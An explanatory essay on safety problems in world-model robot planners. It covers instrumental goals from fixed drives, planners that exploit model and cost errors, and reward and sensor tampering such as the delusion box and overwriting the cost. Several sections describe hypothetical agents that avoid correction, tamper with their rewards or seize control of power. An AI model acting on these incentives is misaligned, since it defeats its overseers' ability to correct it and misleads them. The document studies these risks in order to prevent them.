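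Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, interviewed LeCun after several incidents with rogue AI systems. Two weeks earlier, he had told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that language models are too limited to lead to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). Even if he is right about language models, that does not help show that his own design is safe. He has no doubt that machines will one day match people in all domains, and he hopes that world models will get them there. A robot that did so would be capable of harm, and its safety would depend on the cost module.

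### How a fixed cost leads to instrumental goals

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that the robot would have reasons to escape human control even if the architecture worked and each module did its job. They would come from hunger, pain and curiosity, all drives that LeCun lists.

The simplest case is hunger, as in a hypothetical robot whose cost rises by 10 for every hour its battery is empty. Its world model predicts that if it waits for the staff to recharge it, there is a 20% chance that they will forget and leave the battery empty for five hours. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 0.2 × 5 × 10 = 10. The robot could instead unplug another machine and take its cable, which always works and has a cost of 1 for the effort. The planner will choose the cable because the world model predicts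 that controlling the power supply keeps the battery full, even though nobody wrote a cost term for such control.

The robot pursues control over the power supply as an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps it reach another goal. Byrnes argues more broadly for instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing others from changing one's goals. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a machine sent for coffee can't fetch it when it is dead.

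The other two drives work the same way. If people might cause the robot pain, or fail to protect it from pain, the robot can lower its expected cost by depending on them less. LeCun describes curiosity to Manyika as trying actions whose outcome the model cannot yet predict. People who keep a curious robot in a familiar room would prevent it from lowering its cost.

This problem arises only if the robot can anticipate an empty battery, its world model can predict what people will do, and the robot can influence what they do. If the battery will last six more hours and the planner looks only one hour ahead, waiting has a cost of 0 and taking the cable still has a cost of 1, so the robot waits. A critic that has learned how often waiting ends with an empty battery would bring the problem back, even with the one-hour planner. V-JEPA 2-AC, which plans one step ahead in tabletop tasks, meets none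 of these conditions. LeCun's proposal aims to meet all of them, since it calls for planning at several time scales and for models of other agents.

An instrumental goal is not an extra source of direction under the third test. If an engineer removed the hunger term, the robot would have no reason to take the cable, so the supplied cost still drives the behaviour. LeCun can therefore be right that intelligence adds no drives, even if the robot acts as if it had a drive to take the cable. An engineer who inspected only the cost module would find a harmless-looking term about the battery. To find the plan to take the cable, the engineer would also have to run the world model and the planner.

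Byrnes expects two replies. The first is that designers could delete the three drives. He answers that a capable robot may not be able to learn without curiosity, and that even a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell has the same side effects. The second is that people have hunger, pain and curiosity and still make good colleagues. He answers that people also have innate motives for kindness, friendship and following norms, and that someone without these motives will cooperate only as long as it serves their interests. This weakens LeCun's comparison with staff, because human staff already have those motives, while a robot has only what its designers can write.

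LeCun would naturally respond by adding another guardrail. If taking a cable without permission adds 15 to the cost, that plan totals 16 and the robot waits. But one of Byrnes's other examples, talking the staff into an unnecessary recharge, might have a cost of only 2. After each new prohibition, the planner looks for the lowest-cost plan that no prohibition covers. Engineers may be able to list everything that matters for a robot with a small set of possible actions, but the machines LeCun eventually wants to build would need a more general term that makes them care about what people want.

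### Turning kindness into a number

LeCun describes social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how someone would build them. In his version, engineers record video from the robot's camera while it moves about. People then rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are joyful, whether the robot is in company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. The engineers train a neural network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with a negative weight for pain, then freeze the network and put it into the intrinsic cost.

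Byrnes's counterexample is a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip. The delirious patients keep thanking the robot. Company, interaction, joy and praise all get the highest rating and pain gets the lowest, so the scene could score better than any ordinary day. Byrnes argues that the proposal gives no strong reason to think a robot wouldn't do something similar, though he doesn't claim that one necessarily would.

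The trouble comes from two trained networks that have to score situations unlike their training data. The frozen score has to extend people's ratings to scenes that nobody rated, and the critic has to extend its past experience to plans that nobody has tried. These situations are not a random sample, because the planner searches for low-cost states and favors those given a low cost by mistake as much as those that deserve it. If the robot can also change what its own cameras see, it may find ways to tamper with the score directly.

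A commenter corrected Byrnes's guess about the wiring, pointing out that the intrinsic cost receives the world model's internal representation of a state, not raw video. Byrnes accepted this and thought it might make the first network's task easier, but he saw two new problems. First, people would have to label representations they cannot read. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label may depend on which of the two the representation captures. Second, the representation changes as the world model learns, while the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay the same. Huang's handwritten unsafe region has this second problem when an engineer retrains the encoder.

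Another suggestion in the same discussion was to pretrain a network to predict video, then train a small classifier of human feelings on its embeddings. Byrnes replied that any competent engineer would do this and that it was never the hard part. I-JEPA was also pretrained, but the ball in DotWall still got stuck at the wall.

The drives that Byrnes worries about are the easiest to specify. Hunger and pain can be defined by battery charge and force, which sensors can measure and whose meaning training doesn't change, although the world model still has to predict the readings. No instrument measures whether a person is content, so a designer who follows LeCun's list will have precise terms for the robot's own condition but only learned approximations for the condition of others.

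Byrnes also disputes the assumption behind LeCun's comparison with aeroplanes, that engineers can build first and correct later. He compares the project to breeding a new intelligent species, where nobody would leave the question of whether it will care about people for later. He concedes that human kindness is a decent but not strong argument that a solution exists, since kindness might depend on growing up in a human body and community. LeCun's approach seems reasonable for robots that fail visibly and that people can switch off, and engineers have made other machines safe this way. It becomes much weaker when resisting correction would lower the robot's cost.

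### Leventov's changes to the design

Roman Leventov, who had commented on a draft of Byrnes's post, thought a modified version of the architecture might be made safe. He was less troubled than Byrnes by a robot with competing drives, because people are also torn between selfish and social motives, and because a perfectly obedient robot would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

His main proposal is an "altruism controller", which could be a separate module or part of the critic. It would record how much social and self-serving terms usually contribute to a decision, depending on the situation and the level of planning. Saving power may be a proper basis for choosing how an arm moves, but the plan for a whole day should depend mostly on its effects on people. If social terms normally account for 70% of the cost differences between daily plans, the controller would raise an alarm when the robot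 had chosen a plan in which their share was only 10%. The robot would then reconsider at a higher level, or the configurator would adjust the actor to propose different plans.

This would probably catch the robot that takes the cable, because its plan scores well only on battery charge. It would miss the robot with the heroin drip, because that plan scores well on company, joy and praise, and the controller would rate it as unusually kind. The controller checks the balance between the terms, so its check is reliable only if each term measures the right thing, which Byrnes disputes. Leventov says that the controller could fail, and that a robot able to modify itself could tamper with any module, including the supposedly immutable one.

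To handle unfamiliar situations, he suggests adding many parts to the critic, each trained to judge whether a plan respects what people know about a field such as ethics, psychology or physics. He admits that this would take an enormous amount of new science. One commenter asked him to set aside disagreements about ethics and suppose that only one person's opinion counts. Even then, the commenter wrote, it was unclear what code would implement the idea.

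Leventov had a more practical answer to how a fixed cost can read a changing representation. In the comments under Byrnes's post, he called immutability a matter of degree, since an "immutable" module is one that changes only when engineers release a new version. He suggested that they could slow changes to the upper levels of the world model in the same way, so that the critic, the altruism controller and people's understanding of the machine could keep up. He thought these levels might have to stay nearly unchanged for five years at a time. That would keep the meaning of the cost stable, but the robot could hardly revise its high-level picture of the world during that time and would lack much of what LeCun wanted from a learning machine.

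The central question of what to write into the hard-wired cost remains open. Byrnes was still calling for research on it in December 2025, in a post titled *We need a field of Reward Function Design*.

### What immutability secures

A hard-wired intrinsic cost has the advantage that the same input always produces the same values for each drive. Learning cannot erode the drives, and a careless user or an intruder cannot rewrite them, provided the hardware prevents such changes. A trained DreamerV3 agent acts without a hard-wired cost.

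The guarantee covers only the intrinsic cost module itself. The perception module and the world model, which both learn, determine what numbers the module receives for a given state of the real world. The configurator's weights determine how much each drive counts, and the critic adds its own estimate to the module's output. If the memory stores only the total intrinsic cost, as LeCun describes, the critic will also keep predicting costs based on the old weights after the configurator changes them. LeCun writes that his scheme differs from classical optimal control because the world model and the cost function are learned. For the cost function, this is true of the total but not of the intrinsic part.

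Immutability also makes it harder to say whether the cost is replaceable. A designer could build a second robot with the same world model and different drives, but LeCun's rule against outside changes would prevent anyone from replacing a drive in a working robot, even a mistaken one. People could still change the weights or the subgoals, or take the robot out of service, but an instrumental goal might lead the robot to resist that kind of correction.

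LeCun's proposal separates the training of the world model from the cost less strictly than V-JEPA 2-AC does. The world model would learn mainly by predicting, without a task, but LeCun also wants the cost's gradient to flow back through the world model and the perception module, for learning as well as planning. Using that gradient for learning would let the robot's drives shape the model. Even if the gradient were used only for planning, the curiosity drive would influence which situations the robot records.

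In the discussion under his post, Byrnes wrote that having the world model and the critic as separate data structures with known roles matters because it changes which interventions an engineer might consider. One commenter replied that the labels are confusing, since an actor or a critic may develop a partial world model of its own, and values may leak into the world model. Byrnes answered that he could label the reward and value functions with arbitrary numbers instead of names and still explain, step by step, why the algorithm would try to kill people. The failure he fears can happen even when the world model only predicts, the critic only estimates cost and the planner only plans.

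## How planners exploit errors in the model and the cost

A planner can send a robot somewhere nobody intended, because it searches for low predicted costs and a predicted cost can be low by mistake. Suppose 80 plans are equally good, and the estimate of each plan's cost has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the lowest one, which is about 2.4 below that plan's true cost. With 800 plans, the gap is about 3.2. Cosmos scored 80 candidates in each round of its search, and V-JEPA 2-AC scored 800.

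When all plans are equally good, errors make the planner underestimate the cost of the plan it picks, but they don't lead it to a worse plan. They do harm when they are larger for some kinds of plan than for others. Suppose ordinary plans have a true cost of 5 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. Unusual plans, which the training data hardly cover, have a true cost of 10 and errors with a standard deviation of 3. With 80 plans of each kind, the best-looking plan of either kind appears to cost between 2.5 and 3, so the planner picks each kind about equally often. With 800 of each, the best-looking ordinary plan appears to cost 1.8 and the best-looking unusual one less than 0.5. The planner now usually picks an unusual plan, so searching more plans makes the robot perform worse.

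A low average prediction error therefore says little about the plans a robot will choose. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the planner's loss depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers. If $\hat J$ is the predicted cost, $J$ the true cost, $\varepsilon$ the largest gap, $\hat a$ the chosen plan and $a^*$ the best one, then

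$$J(\hat a)\le\hat J(\hat a)+\varepsilon\le\hat J(a^*)+\varepsilon\le J(a^*)+2\varepsilon$$

A single badly mispredicted plan can make $\varepsilon$ large, however accurate the model is elsewhere.

### A wrong prediction and a wrong score

The estimate can be wrong because the world model mispredicts where a plan leads, or because the cost function gives the wrong score to a correctly predicted outcome.

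Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the damage from wrong predictions. They ran DINO-WM on 148 problems in Wall, a simulated task much like DotWall. The planner drew 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, and the researchers executed its current plan in the simulator after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. When the search ran for 60 rounds, success fell to 28%.

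Tian and colleagues traced the problem to a labelling error. In the released training data, the pictures show the agent moving two units per unit of action, but the stored positions change by only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted half the true change in position for each action. The planner exploited this error by choosing oversized actions. When they fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success after 30 rounds rose to 82%.

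They also checked how much of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans was real. On average, 85% of it was real after 10 rounds of search, but only 44% after 20. This is probably because the plans that remain after a long search are about equally good, so the remaining differences in predicted cost are mostly error.

The planner systematically chose oversized actions because of a mistake in the data, although no supplied cost favoured them. Setting the cost to zero, the check from the first section, would not reveal this bias, because a planner with nothing to minimise doesn't select for errors. The effect is far from universal. In seven of thirteen combinations of world model, task and search method, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, compared with at most 8% in the other six.

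Scoring the real outcome of a plan with the cost can show whether the cost is at fault. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with LeWorldModel in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. For each of 64 starting positions per task, they took 300 plans from the last round of a search and executed them in a simulator. They ranked the plans by the cost of the predicted outcome and by the cost of the real one, then measured how well each ranking correlated with the physical distance from the goal, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 a useless one.

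| Task | Ranking by predicted outcome | Ranking by real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher (bring a jointed arm into a pose) | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Push-T (push a block into position) | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| TwoRoom (move between two rooms) | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Cube (move a cube with a robot arm) | 0.02 | 0.03 |

On Reacher, the cost ranked real outcomes almost perfectly, so the errors came from the predictions. On Cube, the cost couldn't rank even the real outcomes, and four other kinds of world model did no better. The cost on Cube still seems to help the planner find roughly the right plans, but not choose among them. A search had already selected the 300 plans being ranked, and the planner solved about 64% of the problems.

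### Repairs and their price

Correcting the labels fixed one data set, but an engineer who doesn't know about an error needs a more general fix. The model's output gives little warning of such errors. On Wall, the predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones no better than chance, and nearly all the failing plans had predicted end states that looked like ordinary training data. Tian and colleagues compared several ways to keep the planner from choosing such plans.

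| Repair | Success on Wall | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | – |
| Keep each action within the range of the training data | 52% | lower success on Cube and TwoRoom |
| Stop the search early | 56% | someone has to find the right moment on other problems |
| Penalise disagreement among five predictors | 61% | four more predictors to train and run |
| Round-trip check | 76% | one small extra network and 0.2% more planning time |

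The five predictors form an ensemble, and the planner penalizes the kind of disagreement among them that Plan2Explore rewards. The predictors can still all make the same mistake if they learned it from the same data, which may be why the ensemble helped only moderately on Wall.

The round-trip check uses a network that estimates the total movement between two consecutive states. Suppose a plan's moves add up to 10, but the predicted states look like the result of moves that add up to 6. The check adds a penalty proportional to (10 − 6)² = 16 to the plan's cost. It also raised success on Cube from 64% to 79%, so wrong predictions caused failures there too, in addition to the wrong scores that Min and colleagues found. It did not significantly help the six planners that rarely lost a good plan, and success on one of them fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues recommend not adding the check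 to such planners.

Short searches with frequent replanning take even less computation. The released planner for Wall stops searching after 10 rounds and then replans. By its second plan, it had solved 88% of the problems without the check and 89% with it. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on one simulated task, and suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step explain this. But a planner with a short horizon misses detours, and replanning can't undo damage from an earlier plan, such as a broken cup.

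LEAP, which Pham and Bera published in September 2026, combines several of these ideas. In one Push-T problem, they saw LeWorldModel's usual search find a plan with a predicted cost of 4.40, below the 4.75 of an expert's plan, but with a largest action 2.32 times the expert's. LEAP instead starts from a plan proposed by a network trained on expert recordings and refines it by following the gradient of

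$$E(a)=\|\hat z_T-z_g\|^2+10\,E_{\text{state}}(a)$$

The first term is the usual distance from the goal picture's embedding. The second, $E_{\text{state}}$, uses a small decoder to read values such as object positions from the last two predicted embeddings, and is the mean squared error between those values and the goal's. A plan therefore has to match the goal on both terms to get a low cost. After the search, the program projects the plan onto the allowed range, so an action of 2.6 becomes 2 if the limit is 2. It then recalculates the cost because the changed plan may have a different outcome.

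LEAP raised average success on four simulated tasks from 77.5% to 94.8% and planning time from 1.20 to 1.28 seconds per trial. In a smaller test, the success rate was 77.0% with the usual search, 91.0% with LEAP without the decoder term, and 96.5% with the full system. Most of the gain therefore came from the proposal, the gradient search and the projection, which Pham and Bera did not test separately. They point out that neither cost term keeps a plan close to the training data.

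LEAP requires more supervision. Its decoder needs recordings with known positions, the goal has to include numbers as well as a picture, and the proposal network needs expert demonstrations. On Cube, LEAP refines a single proposal, so the final plan probably stays close to what the experts did. The cost function does not include the proposal, so an engineer who reads only that function will not see the experts' influence.

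A regularising term can itself bias the planner. When Pham and Bera penalised movement near the end of a plan, success rose from 91.0% to 94.5% without the decoder term but fell from 96.5% to 94.0% with it. Their explanation is that the penalty favours standing still whether or not the robot has reached the goal.

### Altering the sensor or the cost

The errors described so far exist before the search begins, but a more capable robot could create new ones, for example by covering its camera or overwriting the program that computes its cost. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Whether tampering lowers the planner's total cost depends on exactly which quantities the planner adds up.

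A robot has to put a cup on a shelf. A program receives the camera image and outputs a cost of 1 for every step at which the image does not show the cup on the shelf. The planner looks five steps ahead. If the robot carries the cup to the shelf, the image shows it there from the fourth step on. The robot could also hold a photo of the cup on the shelf in front of the camera from the second step on, or overwrite the program so that it outputs 0 from the third step on.

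| Plan | Predicted readings of the program | Present program applied to predicted images | Present cost applied to predicted cup positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the cup | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hold up the photo | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Overwrite the program | 2 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that predicts its future readings will hold up the photo, and it rates even overwriting the program above doing the task. An agent that applies its present cost to predicted cup positions gains nothing from either trick, because the cup stays where it was. If the agent applies its present cost to predicted images instead (middle column), it has no reason to overwrite the program, but holding up the photo still works.

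DreamerV3 belongs in the left column because its reward predictor learns to predict recorded rewards. Further training would correct its mistake about the stain, but successful tampering makes the recorded reward high, so training would confirm the prediction of high reward. Goal-picture planners such as V-JEPA 2-AC belong in the middle column. A one-step planner at a tabletop has little opportunity to use the photo, but its cost function doesn't rule it out.

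Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave sensor tampering a mathematical form. Their delusion box is a program between the environment and the agent, which the agent can rewrite to change its own observations. An agent that maximises a reward between 0 and 1 can set the box to report 1 forever. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that such a box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

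$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose goal is a particular observation would also use the box, as would an agent rewarded for correct predictions, since it could feed itself a predictable sequence. Of their four agents, only the one that seeks knowledge would not use the box constantly, because the box hides the world it is trying to learn about. They do not claim to have fully proved these conclusions.

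Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility from the state of a learned world model instead of from observations. He illustrates this with his dogs. They are out of sight, but he infers that they are resting in the kitchen, and what he cares about is how they are doing, not whether he sees them. For a history $h$ of observations and actions, a model $q$ and possible hidden states $z$, the utility is

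$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

If the model gives a 90% chance that the cup is on the shelf, and utility is 1 when it is there and 0 otherwise, then $u(h)$ is 0.9. Holding up the photo does not raise this number, because $h$ includes that action and the model can use it to account for the new image. It may lower the number, since the camera no longer shows whether the cup is still there.

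A world model does not by itself prevent self-delusion. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a utility function still favours self-delusion if it counts the reward signal within each modelled state. The utility has to depend on the part of the state that the sensor is meant to measure.

### Protecting the cost from the robot and from its engineers

Everitt and colleagues examined the same idea for tampering with the cost itself. Under current-reward-function optimisation, an agent at time $k$ scores every future state with the reward function it has at time $k$. If $\Theta_t$ stands for the function installed at time $t$, the objective changes as follows:

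$$\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

A plan gains nothing by later installing a function that gives higher rewards, because the sum on the right does not include that function. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) adds that this design is easiest to build when the agent knows its reward function, as a planner with a supplied cost does.

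Everitt and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the installed function wrongly rewards rocks. A user on the grid corrects it when the agent comes by, and special tiles let the agent change it directly. Three agents behave as follows:

- An ordinary reward maximiser uses the tiles to make rocks and diamonds both worth +1, then collects both.
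- An agent that uses its present function, but foresees that a correction would change its later actions, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.
- An agent that uses its present function and plans as if it would choose all later actions by that function neither avoids the user nor seeks the tiles. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds.

Scoring plans with the present cost thus removes the gain from corrupting the cost, but it can give the planner a reason to protect a mistaken cost from correction. Ordinary model-predictive control resembles the agent that ends up collecting diamonds, since the planner scores each sequence as if it would execute every action in it. A critic trained on what the robot actually does after a correction could make the planner resist correction again. The planner may also still avoid being switched off, because being switched off changes the predicted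 world and not just the cost.

The analysis assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines can read the function, the agent may gain by changing it, for instance to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

### What the cost can still misread

In the right-hand column of the shelf example, the cost receives the cup's position directly. A real robot has only its learned representation, so the cost has to read the position from that. Like Huang's handwritten unsafe region, such a cost fails if the representation changes. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model stores 90% confidence in a fact as (0.9, 0.1) and another stores it as (0.1, 0.9), so swapping the models would reverse the robot's goal.

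The representation may also lack information that the cost function depends on. Training on future observations encourages a model to track the cup behind the photo only if a later observation could reveal it, for example when the photo falls down. A model that predicts only a few frames ahead may never learn to distinguish the cup from its picture. Byrnes's worry about a frozen network trained on human ratings also still applies, because a planner can exploit that network's errors without tampering with anything.

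In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard answers the objection that his proposal needs an accurate model. He writes that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is true of accidental errors, but the Wall experiment shows that a planner can seek out the plans its model gets wrong. A model accurate enough for ordinary use may therefore be too inaccurate for a long search.

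### When the agent has to infer its goal from rewards

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an advanced agent that must work out its goal from the rewards people send. If a reward arrives whenever the cup reaches the shelf, the agent can conclude that people want the cup on the shelf, or that the goal is the arrival of the reward. Both fit all the evidence. If the agent holds up the photo once and a reward arrives, that contradicts the cup explanation, but no observation can refute the other one. The agent then has a reason to take control of the reward. In an essay for The Decoder, the researchers conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

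This conclusion is much stronger than experiments with present robots can support. It depends on Cohen and colleagues' assumptions about an agent that can form such hypotheses, plan in an unfamiliar environment and gain control of the reward. Everitt and colleagues wrote that the agents of their time mostly weren't capable of serious tampering.

Another objection, discussed in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, is that a trained agent may not pursue reward. Reward strengthens the behaviour that preceded it, so a robot that never tampered during training may have learned only to carry cups. This is a good objection for DreamerV3, whose trained actor no longer uses the reward, but a weaker one for a planner that searches for the highest predicted reward.

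The argument does not apply to V-JEPA 2-AC, because a robot with a supplied cost does not have to infer its goal from rewards. It becomes relevant if engineers train the cost on human ratings, because the ratings may be consistent with both "the cup is on the shelf" and "the rater thinks the cup is on the shelf".

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including short-sighted planning and imitation, and raise concerns about each. One of them, quantilization, would also help with the errors described at the start of this section. Instead of the best-looking plan, the agent picks one at random from, say, the top tenth. With 800 equally good plans, this lowers the average overestimate of the chosen plan from about 3.2 to 1.8. If the plans differ in quality, it also gives up some real improvement. And if one of the 80 plans in the top tenth involves tampering, the agent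 will pick it once in 80 draws on average, or about every 21 minutes for a robot that plans a new action every 16 seconds, as V-JEPA 2-AC did.

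## Robots that act from prediction without a separate cost

A planner that considers only actions a person might have taken has fewer chances to exploit errors in its world model. A robot can also skip the search over actions and do what it predicts a person would do next. Such a robot needs no cost function, because it learns what to do from recordings of human actions.

A model that predicts what a demonstrator does next is already a policy. Suppose an operator steers a robot arm by remote control to put boxes on shelves, choosing shelf A in 80% of the recordings and shelf B in the rest. A model that receives only the camera image has to predict the movement itself, and it learns to give A a probability of 80%. If a program draws movements from this prediction and sends them to the motors, the robot will put about 80% of the boxes on shelf A. A world model like V-JEPA 2-AC does not learn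 this preference, because it receives the movement as an input.

The same is true of a model trained only on video. If it generates videos starting from a picture of a box in the gripper, the box will go to shelf A in about 80% of them. To act on these predictions, the robot needs only a way to convert the videos into motor commands.

### Three designs

| Design | Input | Training target | Choice of action |
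|---|---|---|---|
| Video generation with action recovery | images, instruction | future video and, separately, the action between two frames | generate a video, then work out the actions that would produce it |
| World-action model | images, instruction, state of the robot | future images or embeddings, together with the actions | generate the actions, with or without the video |
| Vision-language-action model | images, instruction, often the state of the robot | the actions | generate the actions |

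Video generation with action recovery usually takes two networks. The video model learns to remove noise added to real future frames during training. An inverse dynamics model $f$ receives two successive frames and estimates the action between them, for example by minimising $\|f(o_t,o_{t+1})-a_t\|^2$. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes the video model as imagining a possible future and the inverse dynamics model as turning it into executable actions. Another option, listed in the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), is to track the gripper's position through the generated video. If the generated frames show the box on its way to shelf A, they largely determine the actions that the inverse dynamics model recovers. The choice of shelf comes from the video model, so a single network contains both the physics and the operator's preferences.

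A world-action model predicts the future and the actions together. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, present DreamZero, a model with 14 billion parameters from the chip company NVIDIA. They started from a video generator trained on web video and trained it further on about 500 hours of recordings from a remote-controlled robot with two arms. Joint prediction combines the two steps of the previous design:

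$$p(\text{video},\text{actions}\mid\text{past},\text{instruction})=p(\text{video}\mid\text{past},\text{instruction})\;p(\text{actions}\mid\text{past},\text{video})$$

DreamZero learns both factors in one network, using a single squared-error loss for removing noise from video and actions. The robot executes the generated actions without any component scoring the predicted video. The program replaces the generated frames with real ones before the next prediction.

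In unfamiliar surroundings, DreamZero averaged 62.2% progress on ten kinds of task covered in its training, compared with 27.4% for the best vision-language-action model. On ten tasks absent from training, such as untying shoelaces, it averaged 39.5%, compared with 16.3%. These figures include partial credit for unfinished tasks. On 20 new tasks with a Franka arm, DreamZero made 49% progress but finished only 22.5% of the trials.

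Ye and colleagues found that most failures began with errors in the generated video, which the robot then followed accurately. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (Chen, 2026) likewise reports that existing world-action models often predict wrong motions in open-ended settings and then act on them. V-JEPA 2-AC uses predictions to evaluate plans, so a wrong prediction can make it misjudge one, whereas DreamZero uses the prediction itself as the plan.

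Some world-action models do not generate a future when they act. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes experiments with one of them, Fast-WAM, in which removing video prediction from training reduced performance more than skipping video generation at run time. So prediction helps mainly by shaping the network during training, and the robot produces no predicted outcome that a cost function could score.

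NVIDIA presented a newer model, GR00T 2, in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026), its training data included 402,730 hours of video from cameras on working people's heads and 23,500 hours from remote-controlled robots. On 50 unpractised tasks, the robot succeeded in 40% of trials without a demonstration and in 95% after five demonstrations per task. The 95% figure is inflated because NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks from those where the success rate had already passed 80% after five demonstrations. As NVIDIA increased the share of human video from none to all, success on a real robot rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026).

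Vision-language-action models start from a network pretrained on images and text, and learn from recorded robot actions without predicting the scene. In one version, each number in an action becomes one or more tokens, and training minimises $-\ln p(a_t\mid o_t,\text{instruction})$. Lee (2026) notes in *Vision-Predictor-Action* that this is slow. Ten actions of seven numbers each take at least 70 passes through the network, and RT-2, a well-known model of this type, ran at about 1 to 5 decisions per second. Newer models such as π0.5 generate a whole sequence of actions from noise.

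In all three designs, a user can state a goal in words, but the robot's actions also depend on habits learned from the recordings. Ye and colleagues saw pretrained vision-language-action models reach for objects and try to grasp them regardless of the instruction. Similarly, π0.5 failed to lift an object when told only to lift it. DreamZero followed unusual instructions better in their tests, although it also learned from recordings of purposeful behavior.

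### LeWAM, a policy and a planner in one model

Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, built a world-action model that also accepts a supplied cost. Published in October 2026, LeWAM is a JEPA with about 17 million parameters, so it predicts embeddings instead of video. Its encoder turns two recent frames into embeddings, which go to two connected branches:

- The world-model branch receives the next five recorded actions and predicts the embedding that follows them.
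- The policy branch receives the next ten recorded actions mixed with noise, the embedding of a goal picture and the number of steps left to reach it. It learns to recover the actions.

Both branches and the encoder train together, without a reward, on the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{MSE}(\hat z_{t+5},\,z_{t+5})+\mathrm{MSE}(\hat v,\,A-\epsilon)+0.04\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first term trains the world model and the second trains the policy, while SIGReg prevents collapse, as in LeWorldModel. $A$ stands for the recorded actions, $\epsilon$ for random noise and $\hat v$ for the predicted difference between them. If the recorded action is 3 and the noise is 1, the program might show the network a mixture a quarter of the way along, 1.5, and the correct output would be 3 − 1 = 2. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows its own outputs in eight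 small steps. This method is called flow matching.

A policy trained only to minimise squared error would learn the average of the recorded actions, which can be worse than any of them. Fu and colleagues recorded an agent passing a wall through an upper door half the time and a lower door the other half. The flow-matching policy used both doors, while a version that output a single best estimate mostly headed for the lower door and sometimes hit the wall.

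LeWAM can run in two modes. In direct mode, the policy draws ten actions, and the robot executes five of them and looks again. The goal picture is an input to the policy, but nothing computes a cost. In planning mode, the policy and the world model take turns to build several complete plans. The program then adjusts each plan by following the gradient of

$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat z_{t+L}(A),\,z_g\big)+0.01\,\|A-A_{\text{sample}}\|^2$$

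The first term is the usual distance from the goal image. The second is a small penalty for departing from the policy's proposed plan, $A_{\text{sample}}$. The program finally picks the plan with the smallest goal distance, ignoring the penalty.

LeWAM averaged 89.7% success on simulated tasks with a lot of contact between objects, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPA planners. With goals 100 steps away, it averaged 46.2%, compared with 10.9%, and planned 32 times faster. Its success at that distance varied widely by task, from 82.0% for moving a cube to 3.3% for a puzzle with buttons.

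The supplied cost contributed little to these results. On four tasks with nearer goals, direct mode succeeded in 86.7% of trials and planning mode in 91.5%. Planning added 13.4 percentage points on Push-T, 5.3 on one other task and almost nothing on the remaining two. The Push-T recordings were expert runs replayed with added noise, while those for the other three tasks came from scripted experts. The cost may therefore matter more when the recorded behaviour is worse, although four tasks are too few to establish this.

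Much of LeWAM's advantage seems to come from having a policy that proposes sensible actions, because better predictions do not consistently explain the gain. When Fu and colleagues removed the policy and used the cross-entropy method to search for actions with LeWAM's world model, the model did worse than LeWorldModel on Push-T (84.0% against 92.4%) and better on Cube (86.0% against 63.8%).

On a physical robot arm, Fu and colleagues used only direct mode and gave the policy no goal picture. They trained a separate model for each of three tasks on demonstrations from one operator. LeWAM succeeded in 30 of 90 trials, π0.5 in 26 and Diffusion Policy, an older imitation method, in 35. The goal of putting a T-shaped block on its outline appeared only in the demonstrations, so a designer who wanted the block somewhere else would have to record new demonstrations.

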